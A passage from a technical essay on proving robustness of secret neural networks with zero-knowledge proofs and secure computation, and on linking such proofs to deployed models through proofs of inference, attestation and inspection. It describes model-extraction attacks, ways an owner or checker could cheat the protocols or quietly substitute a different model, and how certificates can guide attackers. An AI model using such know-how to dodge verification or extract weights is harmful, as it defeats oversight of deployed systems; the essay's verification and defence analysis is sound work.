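*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a weighted average of the two bounds. Any weight between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the certifier can search for the best weights by gradient descent, much as $\alpha$-CROWN tunes its slopes. A zero-knowledge proof could omit the search and only check that each weight is between 0 and 1.

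Softmax causes a further loss, because each weight depends on every score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Given an interval $[\ell_j,u_j]$ for each score, it finds the minimum of $c_1a_1+\dots+c_Ka_K$, where the $a_j$ are the softmax weights and the $c_j$ are fixed coefficients. The minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its interval. The tokens with the smallest coefficients take their highest scores and the others take their lowest, so after sorting the coefficients the certifier has to compare only $K+1$ cases.

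A proof would not even need the sorting. To check that a number $B$ is a valid lower bound, it is enough to show that

$$\sum_{j}\Bigl[\max(c_j-B,\,0)\,e^{\ell_j}+\min(c_j-B,\,0)\,e^{u_j}\Bigr]\ge 0.$$

For two tokens with coefficients $-1$ and 1 and scores between $-1$ and 1, the best bound is about $-0.762$, where the sum is zero. The condition uses exponentials and a split by sign, and PANDA already handles both with lookups. But PANDA supports only feed-forward networks, and nobody appears to have extended it to attention.

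Even with exact softmax bounds, certificates become scarce as the box grows. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested small attention models that divide an MNIST image into 16 patches and treat each patch as a token. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each method certified:

| Task | $\varepsilon$ | CROWN | With exact softmax bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 0 from 1 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
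| Telling 0 from 1 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Telling 0 from 1 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| All ten digits | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

In a separate test on artificial data, the improved method certified fewer cases as the number of tokens rose: 18 per cent with four tokens, 0.7 per cent with 16, and none with 32 or more. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can get a better bound from the score intervals alone, so further progress would have to use the connections between scores, which the intervals don't capture.

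Normalization layers add another problem. Standard layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation can come close to zero somewhere in the box, a tiny change in the input can cause a very large change in the output. Researchers often change the network to avoid this. Liu and colleagues certify models whose normalization skips the division, and Newhouse and colleagues remove layer normalization.

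### The largest certified transformers

The largest model that Liu and colleagues tested has six layers with vectors of length 512. Its dimensions imply about 9.4 million weights, not counting the word embeddings. They also tested TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Both kinds of model classify reviews as positive or negative. The robustness property requires the classification to stay the same when the embedding of one word moves by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ and the other words stay fixed.

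With tuned weights, the method certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier certifier did for the six-layer model. On two graphics processors, finding the largest distance for one sentence took an average of 16 minutes for the six-layer model on film reviews and almost five minutes for TinyBERT, compared with 11 and 4 seconds for the earlier certifier. All these computations used public model weights. If proving multiplies the running time by a factor close to PANDA's 500, certifying a hidden model of this size would be practical only with the faster certifier or with weights tuned outside the proof.

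In 2025, Newhouse and colleagues obtained a weaker kind of certificate for transformers with up to 145 million parameters by enforcing a Lipschitz bound throughout training. They had to modify self-attention because its ordinary form has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. With a bound below 10, their model predicted the next token correctly 21 per cent of the time, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$.

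A bound of $10^{264}$ is valid but useless as a robustness certificate, because if the leading score were ahead by 1, the certified radius would be about $10^{-264}$. The network is probably far less sensitive than the bound suggests, since its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. *Lipschitz Thinking* also treats attention as the exception among standard layers. Hu and colleagues left attention out of their billion-parameter classifiers because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

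These results are far from covering language models in general use, which have many billions of parameters. The main reason is the bounds. Faster cryptography could shorten a nine-day proof, but it cannot enlarge a radius of $10^{-264}$, which is too small to be useful.

### Why a ball around word embeddings does not cover every prompt

Even a certifier that worked at that scale would not show that a language model is harmless on every prompt. Unlike pixels, words cannot change by small amounts, because a model looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table and no text can produce the points in between. A small ball around one embedding may contain no other word, in which case the certificate is true but covers no other text that anyone could type. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words and that such certificates may have limited practical value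 for language.

Making the ball larger does not solve this, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences and so have similar embeddings. A ball around "good" that is large enough to include "excellent" may also include "bad", and a model that judges reviews should change its answer when "good" is replaced with "bad". Some researchers instead draw a box around the embeddings of chosen alternatives, such as synonyms. This fits the purpose better, and a certifier like Liu and colleagues' can work with such boxes.

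If the list of alternatives is short, the owner may not need a certifier, because they could run the model on every variant and prove each answer separately. But the number of variants grows quickly. Five words with ten synonyms each give $11^5$ sentences, or about 161,000, which makes a single certificate for the whole box attractive again.

Besides replacing a word, users and attackers can rephrase the whole request, add a paragraph or switch to another language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens. Balls around a few thousand test prompts cover almost none of them, and an attacker will look for a prompt outside the balls.

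Local robustness is also the wrong property for this purpose. It means that the answer stays the same near $x_0$, whatever that answer is. If the model gives dangerous instructions at $x_0$, a robustness certificate shows that it also gives them for similar prompts. A certificate for a refusal is more useful, but it covers only prompts close to one the model already refuses.

The owner could certify harmlessness only after defining it as a condition on the model's output. For a classifier, the condition is an inequality between a few scores. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the condition would have to cover whole texts and every path by which the model could produce them. A second network could score texts for harm, and the owner could try to certify an inequality on that score. The result would depend on those scores,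 which might be wrong for exactly the texts an attacker would look for.

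## What the proof reveals, and how to hide the test inputs too

A zero-knowledge proof hides only the witness. From a PANDA certificate, the checker still learns:

- the number of layers, their sizes and the activation function
- the input $x_0$, the radius $\varepsilon$, and the claim's matrix $C$ and vector $u$
- that CROWN succeeded on this input
- over a series of inputs, which ones the owner could not certify.

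PANDA keeps its scaling factors among the committed values. Publishing them could reveal the rough size of the largest number in each matrix.

### Hiding the architecture

The architecture can be a trade secret too, but many systems for proving facts about hidden networks reveal it, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Zhong and colleagues suggest padding the network with dummy layers and weights before committing to it.

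Widening a layer is easy, because a dummy neuron with zero weights always outputs zero and leaves every bound unchanged. Adding a layer takes more care. A dummy ReLU layer can copy the outputs of the ReLU layer before it, because they are never negative and a second ReLU doesn't change them. But CROWN's lower bounds on those outputs can be negative. In the earlier example with margin $2.75+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, CROWN's lower line only shows that each ReLU output is at least $-1$, so CROWN treats the dummy neurons as undecided and gives them loose lines of their own. The lower bound on the margin drops from 0.25 to $-0.125$, and CROWN no longer certifies the input.

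The owner can avoid this loss by adding a constant (here 1) in the dummy layer and subtracting it in the next layer. The dummy neurons' intervals then contain no negative numbers, so CROWN's lines are exact there and the bound returns to 0.25. This works only for ReLU, because a sigmoid or tanh layer cannot copy its inputs exactly.

Padding also makes proofs larger and slower to produce. Padding a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 neurons per layer to four layers would raise the proving time from about 42 to 226 seconds and the proof's size from 4 to 17 megabytes. The checker would still learn an upper limit on the network's size.

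Other proof systems hide the architecture directly. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lets the owner commit to the architecture and prove that it is valid. For VGG16, an image classifier, proving 64 runs together took 30 per cent longer than with the leading scheme that reveals the architecture. The matrix proof system by Cong and colleagues hides the architecture by proving that a valid proof exists, without showing that proof. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, describe a faster method for deep networks and expect it to scale to a billion parameters.

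These systems prove ordinary runs of a network, and nobody appears to have adapted them to CROWN. PANDA's checker uses the public architecture to work out which proofs to expect, so a version with a hidden architecture would need another way to detect missing proofs.

### Why a threshold reveals less than a margin

PANDA's last step proves that $u-U\ge 0$, where $U$ is the computed upper limit and $u$ is the threshold. The checker learns that $U$ is at most $u$, but not the value of $U$.

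Publishing the bound would reveal much more. At $(1,\,0)$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$, both hidden neurons in the example are always on, so CROWN's lower bound on A's margin is exact and equals 2.55. At $(1,\,0.1)$ with the same radius, it is 2.75. The checker could conclude that the margin grows by 2 for each unit of $x_2$, which is a fact about the weights. With a very small radius, the bound almost equals the difference between two raw scores.

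Raw scores help an attacker steal a network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) reports that early attacks recovered weights from exact scores, while newer ones use only the winning class. When an attacker sees only the class, the changes in neurons' states that directly reveal the weights become exponentially harder to observe as the network gets deeper.

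The threshold must stay fixed to protect the bound. A checker who can choose a new $u$ after each answer can halve the range of possible bounds each time, so 14 answers can locate a bound among 16,384 values. The same search over $\varepsilon$ would find the largest radius that CROWN can certify. Both sides should agree on one threshold and one radius before the test. If the threshold includes an allowance for rounding error, the owner should round that allowance up generously, because its exact size depends on the weights and could reveal information about them.

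### What refusals reveal

When a certificate is missing, the checker can infer that CROWN's bound probably fell short of the threshold. This can reveal something that no query to the network would. Suppose A's margin is $0.5+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, computed by two identical neurons, with $x$ between $-1$ and 1. The margin is always 0.5, but CROWN's bound is $-0.5$, so the owner cannot certify it. CROWN would certify another network of the same shape that ignores both neurons and outputs 0.5 directly. The two networks give identical answers to every input, but the checker can distinguish them by whether the owner provides a certificate.

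In a test with 300 inputs, the leak is small. The pattern of successes and refusals carries at most 300 bits, while the 2.9 million weights of PANDA's largest networks take up about 40 million bits at 14 bits each. The risk is greater if the owner certifies live queries, because an attacker can then choose the inputs and collect answers indefinitely. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an attack that used only class labels to recover almost all the neurons of trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98 per cent of random inputs. The attack needed a very large number of queries even for these tiny networks, so it is not yet a practical threat to large ones.

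Successful certificates can help attackers too, as Cullen and colleagues point out. If a certificate shows that no input within distance 0.1 changes the answer, for example, an attacker can skip that region and search further out. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates in its search and found harmful changes up to 55 per cent smaller than the next best attack did. FairProof would probably help such an attacker more than PANDA would, because it publishes a radius for each input.

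The owner could hide individual refusals by proving only that at least 297 of 300 inputs passed. For each input, the owner would commit to a secret bit $b$, equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and prove that

$$b(b-1)=0,\qquad b\,(u-U)\ge 0.$$

A failed input cannot have $b=1$, because $u-U$ is negative. The owner would prove that the 300 bits add up to at least 297. An honest CROWN run satisfies PANDA's other constraints even when the final bound is too high, so the owner can include the failed inputs without revealing which ones failed. PANDA does not offer this option, but it would add little work. The inputs should come with agreed labels, because a $C$ built from the network's own predictions would reveal those predictions.

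### PANDA's prototype does not keep the weights secret

All of this assumes that the proof is zero-knowledge. The program that Zhong and colleagues tested does not produce such proofs, because they built it with simpler, non-zero-knowledge versions of its three cryptographic tools. They warn that it "provides no zero-knowledge guarantee" and that owners should not use it directly to protect confidential weights.

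The earlier sum-check example can leak the secret weights because it ends with the value $-29$, which is the sum of the four weights multiplied by public coefficients. Four such values at different random points would normally be enough to solve for all four weights. In a real proof, the values have about 254 bits and the weights are small integers, so a single value could be enough for such a small network. The full protocol hides these values with random masks.

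Zhong and colleagues expect the masks to slow proving by a small constant factor. If that factor were two, a confidential proof for the largest ReLU network would take about seven and a half minutes.

### Computing the bound without showing the input

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof cannot hide the test input from the network's owner, who has to run CROWN on it. That is a problem if the input is a patient's record or a classified image.

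SecureCROWN, by Song and colleagues, solves this with secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. The owner contributes the weights, and the checker contributes the input, the radius and the two classes to compare. Both know the architecture.

They first split every secret number into two random-looking shares. Working modulo 100, for example, the owner could split the weight 7 into 62 and 45, keep 62 and send 45 to the checker. Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight. The checker splits its own data in the same way. SecureCROWN works modulo $2^{64}$ and uses 26 bits for the fractional part.

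Each party can add shared numbers without help, by adding its own shares. To multiply $x$ and $y$, they need shares of random numbers $a$, $b$ and $c=ab$, which a trusted dealer hands out beforehand. They reveal $e=x-a$ and $d=y-b$ to each other and use

$$xy = c + d\,a + e\,b + e\,d.$$

With $x=7$, $y=3$, $a=5$ and $b=9$, this gives $45-30+18-12=21$. The revealed differences disclose nothing about $x$ and $y$, because $a$ and $b$ are random and used only once.

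CROWN's choice of lines is harder, because it depends on the signs of secret numbers. Song and colleagues replace the three cases for a ReLU on $[l,u]$ with a single formula for the slope:

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(u)}{\mathrm{ReLU}(u)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-l)+\epsilon_s}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon_s=0.0001$ prevents division by zero. The slope is 0 for a neuron that is always off, almost 1 for one that is always on, and about 0.75 for the interval $[-1,3]$. A similar formula gives the lines' constants without splitting into cases.

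The parties still have to compute each ReLU without learning the sign of its input. They use function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys, one for each party. Here the function tests whether a secret number is negative. Both parties see the number plus a random mask that neither knows. Each applies its key to this masked number and gets a share of the answer, which they use to compute shares of the ReLU's output.

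The slope formula also needs a division. The parties get a rough value $w$ for $1/x$ from a table and improve it with one Newton–Raphson step,

$$w\leftarrow w\,(2-xw),$$

which roughly doubles the number of correct digits. For $x=4$, it turns 0.24 into 0.2496. The step uses only multiplication and subtraction, so the parties can carry it out on shares.

The owner and the checker run all of CROWN this way. The owner then sends its share of the final bound to the checker, who adds the two shares together to see whether the bound is above zero. The owner learns neither the input nor the result.

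However, the checker learns the bound itself. It could choose a tiny radius to learn nearly the exact score difference, and the owner would not notice because the radius is also secret. Testing the bound's sign while the bound is still secret-shared, and revealing only the result of that test, would be safer but would require one more comparison.

### How SecureCROWN performed

Song and colleagues tested eight fully connected ReLU networks, using four processor threads and simulated network connections. The round-trip delay was 0.05 milliseconds on the local network and 40 or 60 milliseconds on the wide-area networks. Each run compared one pair of classes.

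| Network | Data exchanged during the run | Data prepared beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.8 MB | 39 MB |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 256 | 32 MB | 1.6 GB |
| MNIST, 7 layers of 256 | 239 MB | 11.9 GB |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 200 | 604 MB | 31 GB |

The smallest network took as little as 0.1 seconds. The largest, which classifies small colour photographs and has about 0.9 million weights, took 151 to 200 seconds. Each query uses up its own prepared data, so 300 queries on this network would need more than 9 terabytes. Convolutional networks would be harder. A simple extension of the method to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, would have to exchange terabytes of data.

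SecureCROWN gave the same answer as ordinary CROWN on every tested input, including many close to the limit of what CROWN could certify. But this does not prove that its bounds are always valid. On $[-1,3]$, for example, the constant $\epsilon_s$ puts the upper line at about 2.99993 when $z=3$, below the true value of 3. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this error could change an answer when the bound is close to zero, and leave a correction to future work.

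### Which assumption fails first between rivals

SecureCROWN hides more than a zero-knowledge proof does, but it relies on more trust:

| | Full PANDA protocol | SecureCROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the test input | Owner and checker | Checker only |
| What the checker learns | Whether the bound meets the threshold | The bound |
| Conduct required of the owner | None, because a false proof fails | Must follow the protocol |
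| Conduct required of the checker | None | Must follow the protocol |
| Outside help | None | A trusted dealer |
| Who can check the result | Anyone with the proof | Nobody outside the two parties |

If the two parties are rivals, the assumption most likely to fail is that both follow the protocol. The owner could easily cheat by adding 1 to its final share. If the true bound is $-0.5$, the checker will then compute 0.5 and conclude that the network is robust. Nothing in the protocol would reveal the change.

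The checker can cheat too. *Muse* describes an attack on similar protocols for running a hidden network on private inputs. A client who broke the protocol's rules learned the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only the network's answers. Nobody appears to have tried this on SecureCROWN, but its security proof does not cover a checker who breaks the rules. The checker could also lie about the result. The owner never sees the bound, and the checker has no proof to show a third party, so an outside body could not settle a dispute.

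The trusted dealer is another weak point, because a dealer who secretly worked with one side could reveal the masks that protect the other side's data. Rivals could avoid relying on a dealer by generating the random numbers together with a further cryptographic protocol, but this would take more computation.

To detect cheating, the parties can attach a secret tag to every shared value. The tag for $x$ is $kx$, where $k$ is a random key that neither party knows. Anyone who adds 1 to $x$ must also add $k$ to the tag, which would require guessing the key. Song and colleagues estimated the extra work by running their algorithm in general-purpose software with and without such protection, on an MNIST network with five layers of 256 neurons. Protection increased the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the data exchanged from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes, which would take about 40 hours to send over a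 600-megabit connection.

A specialised version would probably be much faster, since SecureCROWN without protection takes only 4.3 seconds and 113 megabytes on the same network. Some of its parts already exist. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a comparison method that withstands cheating and is designed for running networks on private data.

Tags alone would not stop the owner from entering a different network at the start. *Fusion* (2022) considers this threat for private inference, where a provider might secretly use a low-quality model. In a robustness test, the owner could enter a trivially robust network that gives every input the same class. A secure version would also need a proof that the owner's shares add up to the committed weights. Until someone builds such a version, rivals would do better to use a zero-knowledge proof and reveal fresh test inputs after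 the commitment, unless the inputs have to stay secret.

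## Linking the proof to the model in use

A certificate applies to the committed weights but doesn't prove that those weights are the ones in use. A hospital could commit to a robust network, produce 300 certificates for it, and then use a different network on its patients without invalidating any of the certificates.

To close this gap, the checker needs evidence that the deployed model's answers come from the committed network. The owner can prove this in zero knowledge for every answer or for a random sample. Alternatively, both sides can rely on hardware that reports what it has loaded, with inspectors guarding it.

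### A proof with every answer

With each answer, the owner can send a proof of inference that uses the same commitment as the certificates. For the networks PANDA can certify, this proof adds little work. One pass through its largest network computes 3,072 activations, while a certificate needs about 22 million lookups for signs alone.

Language models take far more computation, but proofs for them have improved quickly. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system to catch providers who secretly serve a smaller model to save money. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and presents its own system as the first to prove every token of a reply efficiently. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve (*Progress on provable inference for large language models*,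 2026).

| System | Language model | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | GPT-2, 125 million parameters | 38 seconds for one run, on a laptop |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 tokens per second |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 tokens per second |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second, on one H100 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second, on one H100 |

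The H100 is an Nvidia graphics processor for AI. The hardware and text lengths differ, so the table doesn't rank the systems. Gailly and colleagues reached 31 tokens per second by distributing the work over several machines.

Attestable's figures are the hardest to assess. The company launched in August 2026, announcing that it had solved a problem "considered impossible". noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* compares that announcement with the company's technical post, in which Attestable calls the results "alpha" and limits the text to 16,000 tokens, one sixteenth of what the model can normally handle. The post doesn't name a proof system or analyze soundness, and noze found nothing public that would let outsiders repeat the measurements.

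FlashProve's code is public. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the developers proved the protocol's soundness in Lean and wrote two checkers, a slow reference version in Lean and a fast one in C++. They don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so a skeptic would still have to compare them.

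Llama 4 Maverick has about 140,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in PANDA's tests. Even the largest transformer that Liu and colleagues certified, without hiding its weights, is more than 40,000 times smaller than Maverick. An owner can therefore prove that a very large model wrote a particular reply, but not that the model is robust around the prompt. The proof of inference needs no bounds over a region of inputs and has to cover only the 17 billion parameters that Maverick uses for each token.

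Proving every reply would still take a lot of computation. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, it reaches full speed only on batches of 24 requests, which take almost four minutes. The user would get the reply first and the proof later. Each request can have at most 1,024 tokens, and its proof takes up about 19 megabytes. A service with a million such requests a day would produce 19 terabytes of proofs, and checking them all would take about 240 processor threads running continuously.

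### Random spot checks

The owner can avoid most of this work by proving only a random sample of past answers, following the schedule that South and colleagues suggested. At FlashProve's lower figure, proving 1 per cent of answers would increase GPU time by 72 per cent, and proving 0.1 per cent by about 7 per cent.

If the checker samples each reply with probability $q$ and the owner uses another model for $k$ of them, the chance that the sample misses every substitution is $(1-q)^k$. For $q=0.01$, an owner who swaps 300 replies goes undetected less than 5 per cent of the time, but one who swaps ten goes undetected 90 per cent of the time. Spot checks therefore work well against an owner who routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but poorly against one who needs a different answer only once or twice.

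As with certificates for live queries, the checker must sample from a complete log that the owner can't edit. If the owner signs every reply, users can keep the signed copies and compare them with the log. An owner who uses the model internally has no outside users to make this comparison, so nobody would notice a missing entry.

### Hardware that reports what it has loaded

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they run, a process called attestation. For a certified network, it could work as follows:

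1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads.
3. That software reads the weights, recomputes the commitment from them and compares it with the published one.
4. The chip signs a report of the result, together with a random number from the checker that shows the report is new.

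The report should also include a key with which the attested software signs its answers. Otherwise, the owner could attest one machine and answer queries from another.

Attestation slows the network down very little. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) simulated a system that combines attested H100s with random zero-knowledge checks. The system kept 99 per cent of the normal throughput but added $0.07 per query, which would come to $70,000 a day at a million queries a day.

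The checker has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including to keep their keys secure. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) notes that such hardware typically has limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and that current versions don't suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Physical attacks are a serious concern here because the owner has the machine and a motive to tamper with it.

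The software can fail too. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two incidents at companies that sell attested inference. In one, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. In the other, attackers exploited a flaw in the attested software through a function for updating the model's weights. The attestation correctly identified the software, but the software was still unsafe. A function that can change the weights after the machine has started is also a problem for the checker, because the commitment was compared with the earlier weights.

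If both sides trust the hardware, they may not need a zero-knowledge certificate. Tinfoil (2026) describes a "clean room" in which a lab supplies the weights, an auditor supplies the test, and only the agreed results leave the protected machine. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes running safety benchmarks this way so that users can later confirm they are using the model that passed. A certifier could also run on the protected machine, which would avoid the slow proof and let the owner use a stronger certifier than CROWN.

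Unlike an attested test result, the zero-knowledge certificate doesn't depend on the chip. If someone later extracts the signing key, every attested result becomes doubtful. The certificate remains valid for the committed weights, although the evidence that those weights were running is lost.

### Physical inspection

Inspectors can't identify a network by looking at a server, so they still need a hash or a proof. Their job is to stop the owner from interfering with the machine that produces it. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least detect and record them. Inspectors could also check that users get answers only from the sealed machines. This requires access to the building, repeat visits and a rule for repairs, and the owner may worry about what else the inspectors see.

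| Method | What the checker has to assume | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with every answer | The proof system is sound | 72 to 94 times the GPU time, for FlashProve |
| Proofs for 1% of answers | The log is complete and the sample unpredictable | About 0.7 to 0.9 times the GPU time |
| Attested hardware | The maker is honest, the software has no serious flaws and nobody tampers with the chip | Little extra computation |
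| Inspection | Inspectors see every relevant machine and would notice tampering | Staff, site access and some secrecy |

For a small network, proving every answer is the best choice because it takes little work and requires the least trust. For a large language model, attested hardware combined with proofs of randomly chosen answers seems more realistic, since a cheating owner would have to defeat both.

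### When the weights match but the system differs

Even if the committed weights are running, other parts of the system can change what the certificate means.

The certificate's radius applies to the input after **preprocessing**. If the hospital's software multiplies a blood value by 10, a certified radius of 0.1 covers a change of only 0.01 in the original value. If the software sorts patients into age groups, a change from 64 to 65 may move the input far outside the certified box. The owner can merge a simple rescaling into the first layer and certify the combined network. Both the certificate and the proof of inference have to cover more complicated preprocessing.

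The copy of a model that serves users often uses different arithmetic from the network in the proof. In FlashProve's tests, the proofs covered a 4-bit version of Maverick, while the ordinary service used for comparison ran an 8-bit version. *Jolt Atlas* changes the network more noticeably. To keep its lookup tables small, it divides the inputs of selected activations by 4 without adjusting anything else. For an input of 1, tanh then outputs 0.24 instead of 0.76. *Jolt Atlas* treats the overall effect as insignificant in practice, but a robustness certificate for the original network would not apply to the altered one. The owner therefore has to certify, prove and serve the same quantized network.

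Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, sometimes through a small separate file of numbers that the software adds to them when it runs. In that case the main weights file still has the right hash, so an attested program has to check the extra file too. A proof of inference would expose the change whenever it altered the answer, because the committed network would not return that answer.

**Surrounding software** turns scores into actions. In the earlier two-neuron example, class A leads by 2.75 at $(1,\,0)$ and by 0.75 at $(1,\,-1)$, so the certificate correctly shows that A wins at both points. But if the software acts only when the lead is above 2, it acts at the first point and not at the second. The owner would have to certify the condition the software uses, in this case by setting $u=-2$. With a language model, the software might request ten replies and choose one. A valid proof for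 each reply would not show how the software chose.

*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) found that most work on proofs for machine learning covers inference, with much less on data preprocessing and training.

### What each update requires

Even a tiny change to the network requires a new commitment, new certificates and fresh test inputs. In the two-neuron example, lowering one constant made the network lose its robustness.

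Producing 300 certificates for a network like PANDA's largest ReLU network would take 19 hours on a single core, so the owner could just about keep up with daily updates. Finding the inputs would be harder, since daily updates would use up 109,500 a year.

Frequent updates also give a bad network more chances to pass. If the owner submitted 52 networks in a year, each with certificates missing for 1 per cent of inputs, there would be about a 93 per cent chance that at least one would pass a 300-input test. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, each test would need 692 inputs, which would take about 43 hours to prove on one core.

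The owner should keep the old version running until the checker has accepted the new certificates. This delay is a problem if the update fixes a security flaw, so the owner and checker need to agree beforehand on how long an uncertified version may run. A network that keeps learning from its users would never have a fixed version to certify.

The owner can sometimes reuse old certificates after updating the model. Suppose an update changes only the constants in the last layer, each by at most $d$. The lead of one class over another can then fall by at most $2d$, so any certificate that proved a lead of more than $2d$ still guarantees the answer. The owner would only need to prove that the last layer's constants changed by at most $d$ and that all the other weights stayed the same. PANDA's type of commitment suits this proof, because dividing one commitment by another gives a commitment to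 the difference.

A large model may need new commitments even if its weights don't change. Pogorelec reports that committing to Maverick takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, enough for about 16 days at a million requests a day. The owner would then have to prove that the new commitment contains the same weights, or certificates tied to the old commitment would no longer apply.

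### A second model elsewhere

All these methods start from a network or a machine that the owner has declared. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the owner knows weights with a certain property, but not that the owner has no other weights. If the owner runs another network in a different building, there is no commitment to compare it with and no report to check, and every proof about the declared network remains valid.

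A user who rejects every answer without a proof is safe from the second network. But this doesn't help if the owner keeps that network's answers and acts on them privately.

Proofs of inference could help account for declared hardware. Razzaq suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to confirm that chips are serving a model, which would leave less spare capacity for other work. But regulators would first need a complete list of the chips, and they would also struggle to find out what the owner had trained. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that rules based on the amount of computation used in training currently depend on developers' own reports, because no technical method exists to verify that amount.

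Large models need many chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders may notice. The networks that owners can certify today are much easier to hide. At 14 bits per weight, PANDA's largest takes up about 5 megabytes and would run on an ordinary phone.

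## What an accepted certificate tells a rival state

A rival state that checks and accepts the certificate knows that the network's outputs stay within stated limits on stated regions of inputs, provided that the proof is sound, the certifier rounds its bounds outward, and the rival is satisfied that the certified network is the one in use. How useful this knowledge is depends on what the rival was worried about.

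A claim can be true but irrelevant, or relevant but too weak to change what the rival does. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the network has a dangerous fault, and will take its missiles off high alert only if that chance falls below 5 per cent. A network without the fault would pass the agreed test 90 per cent of the time. If a faulty network would pass half the time, because the test misses many of the dangerous inputs, the chance of a fault after a pass is

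$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.9}\approx 0.058.$$

A rival state learns something from an accepted certificate, but not enough by itself to take its missiles off alert. The cryptography guarantees only that the network really passed the check, and the value of a pass depends on how closely the check matches the danger. If a faulty network would pass only 5 per cent of the time, the chance of a fault after a pass is 0.6 per cent, which is low enough for the rival to take its missiles off alert.

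### What a rival wants to know

A rival may want to know whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a pathogen. A single successful answer would prove that it does. To prove that it doesn't, the owner would have to cover every possible prompt and define mathematically which answers are dangerous, and certificates for language models are far from doing either. With a small network, the rival learns more from the public architecture than from the certificate, because a network with 784 inputs and ten output scores can't write instructions, whatever its weights are.

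A rival state may also worry about whether a weapon stays under human control. Part of this can be stated as a claim about the network's inputs and outputs. Suppose the network has an input that is 1 if an officer has approved firing and 0 otherwise. "The network never selects firing without approval" is then a region claim, which holds if the score for holding fire stays above the score for firing whenever that input is 0 and every other input is anywhere in its permitted range. PANDA would need a small extension to prove this, because it uses the same $\varepsilon$ for every input. CROWN's bounds would probably also be too loose over such a wide region unless the network had few inputs. A switch outside the network could enforce the same rule and would be easier to inspect. Neither the proof nor the switch would show whether officers approve whatever the system recommends.

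A rival may also want to know whether the owner has exceeded an agreed limit, such as a cap on training computation, but it cannot learn this from bounds on the network's outputs.

Local robustness mainly protects the owner against slight tampering with the network's inputs, and in a conflict the rival is most likely to do the tampering. The rival, however, usually wants protection from the owner's system.

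### Systems with a numerical specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more useful guarantee, which would need three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The paper points out that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs depend on inputs, not what happens as a result. A CROWN certificate has this limitation because it includes no world model.

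In a narrow system, the missing parts can be simple. Take an uncrewed patrol boat that must stay at least 50 metres from a rival's ships. Its network receives the distance to the nearest ship and the boat's speed, and returns how hard to brake. Suppose the owner proves that the network always commands a deceleration of at least 0.5 metres per second squared when the distance is at most 200 metres and the speed at most 10 metres per second. The world model assumes that the distance reading is correct, the boat slows down as commanded and the ship stays still. A boat that starts braking 200 metres away then stops within

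$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{10^2}{2\times0.5}=100\text{ metres},$$

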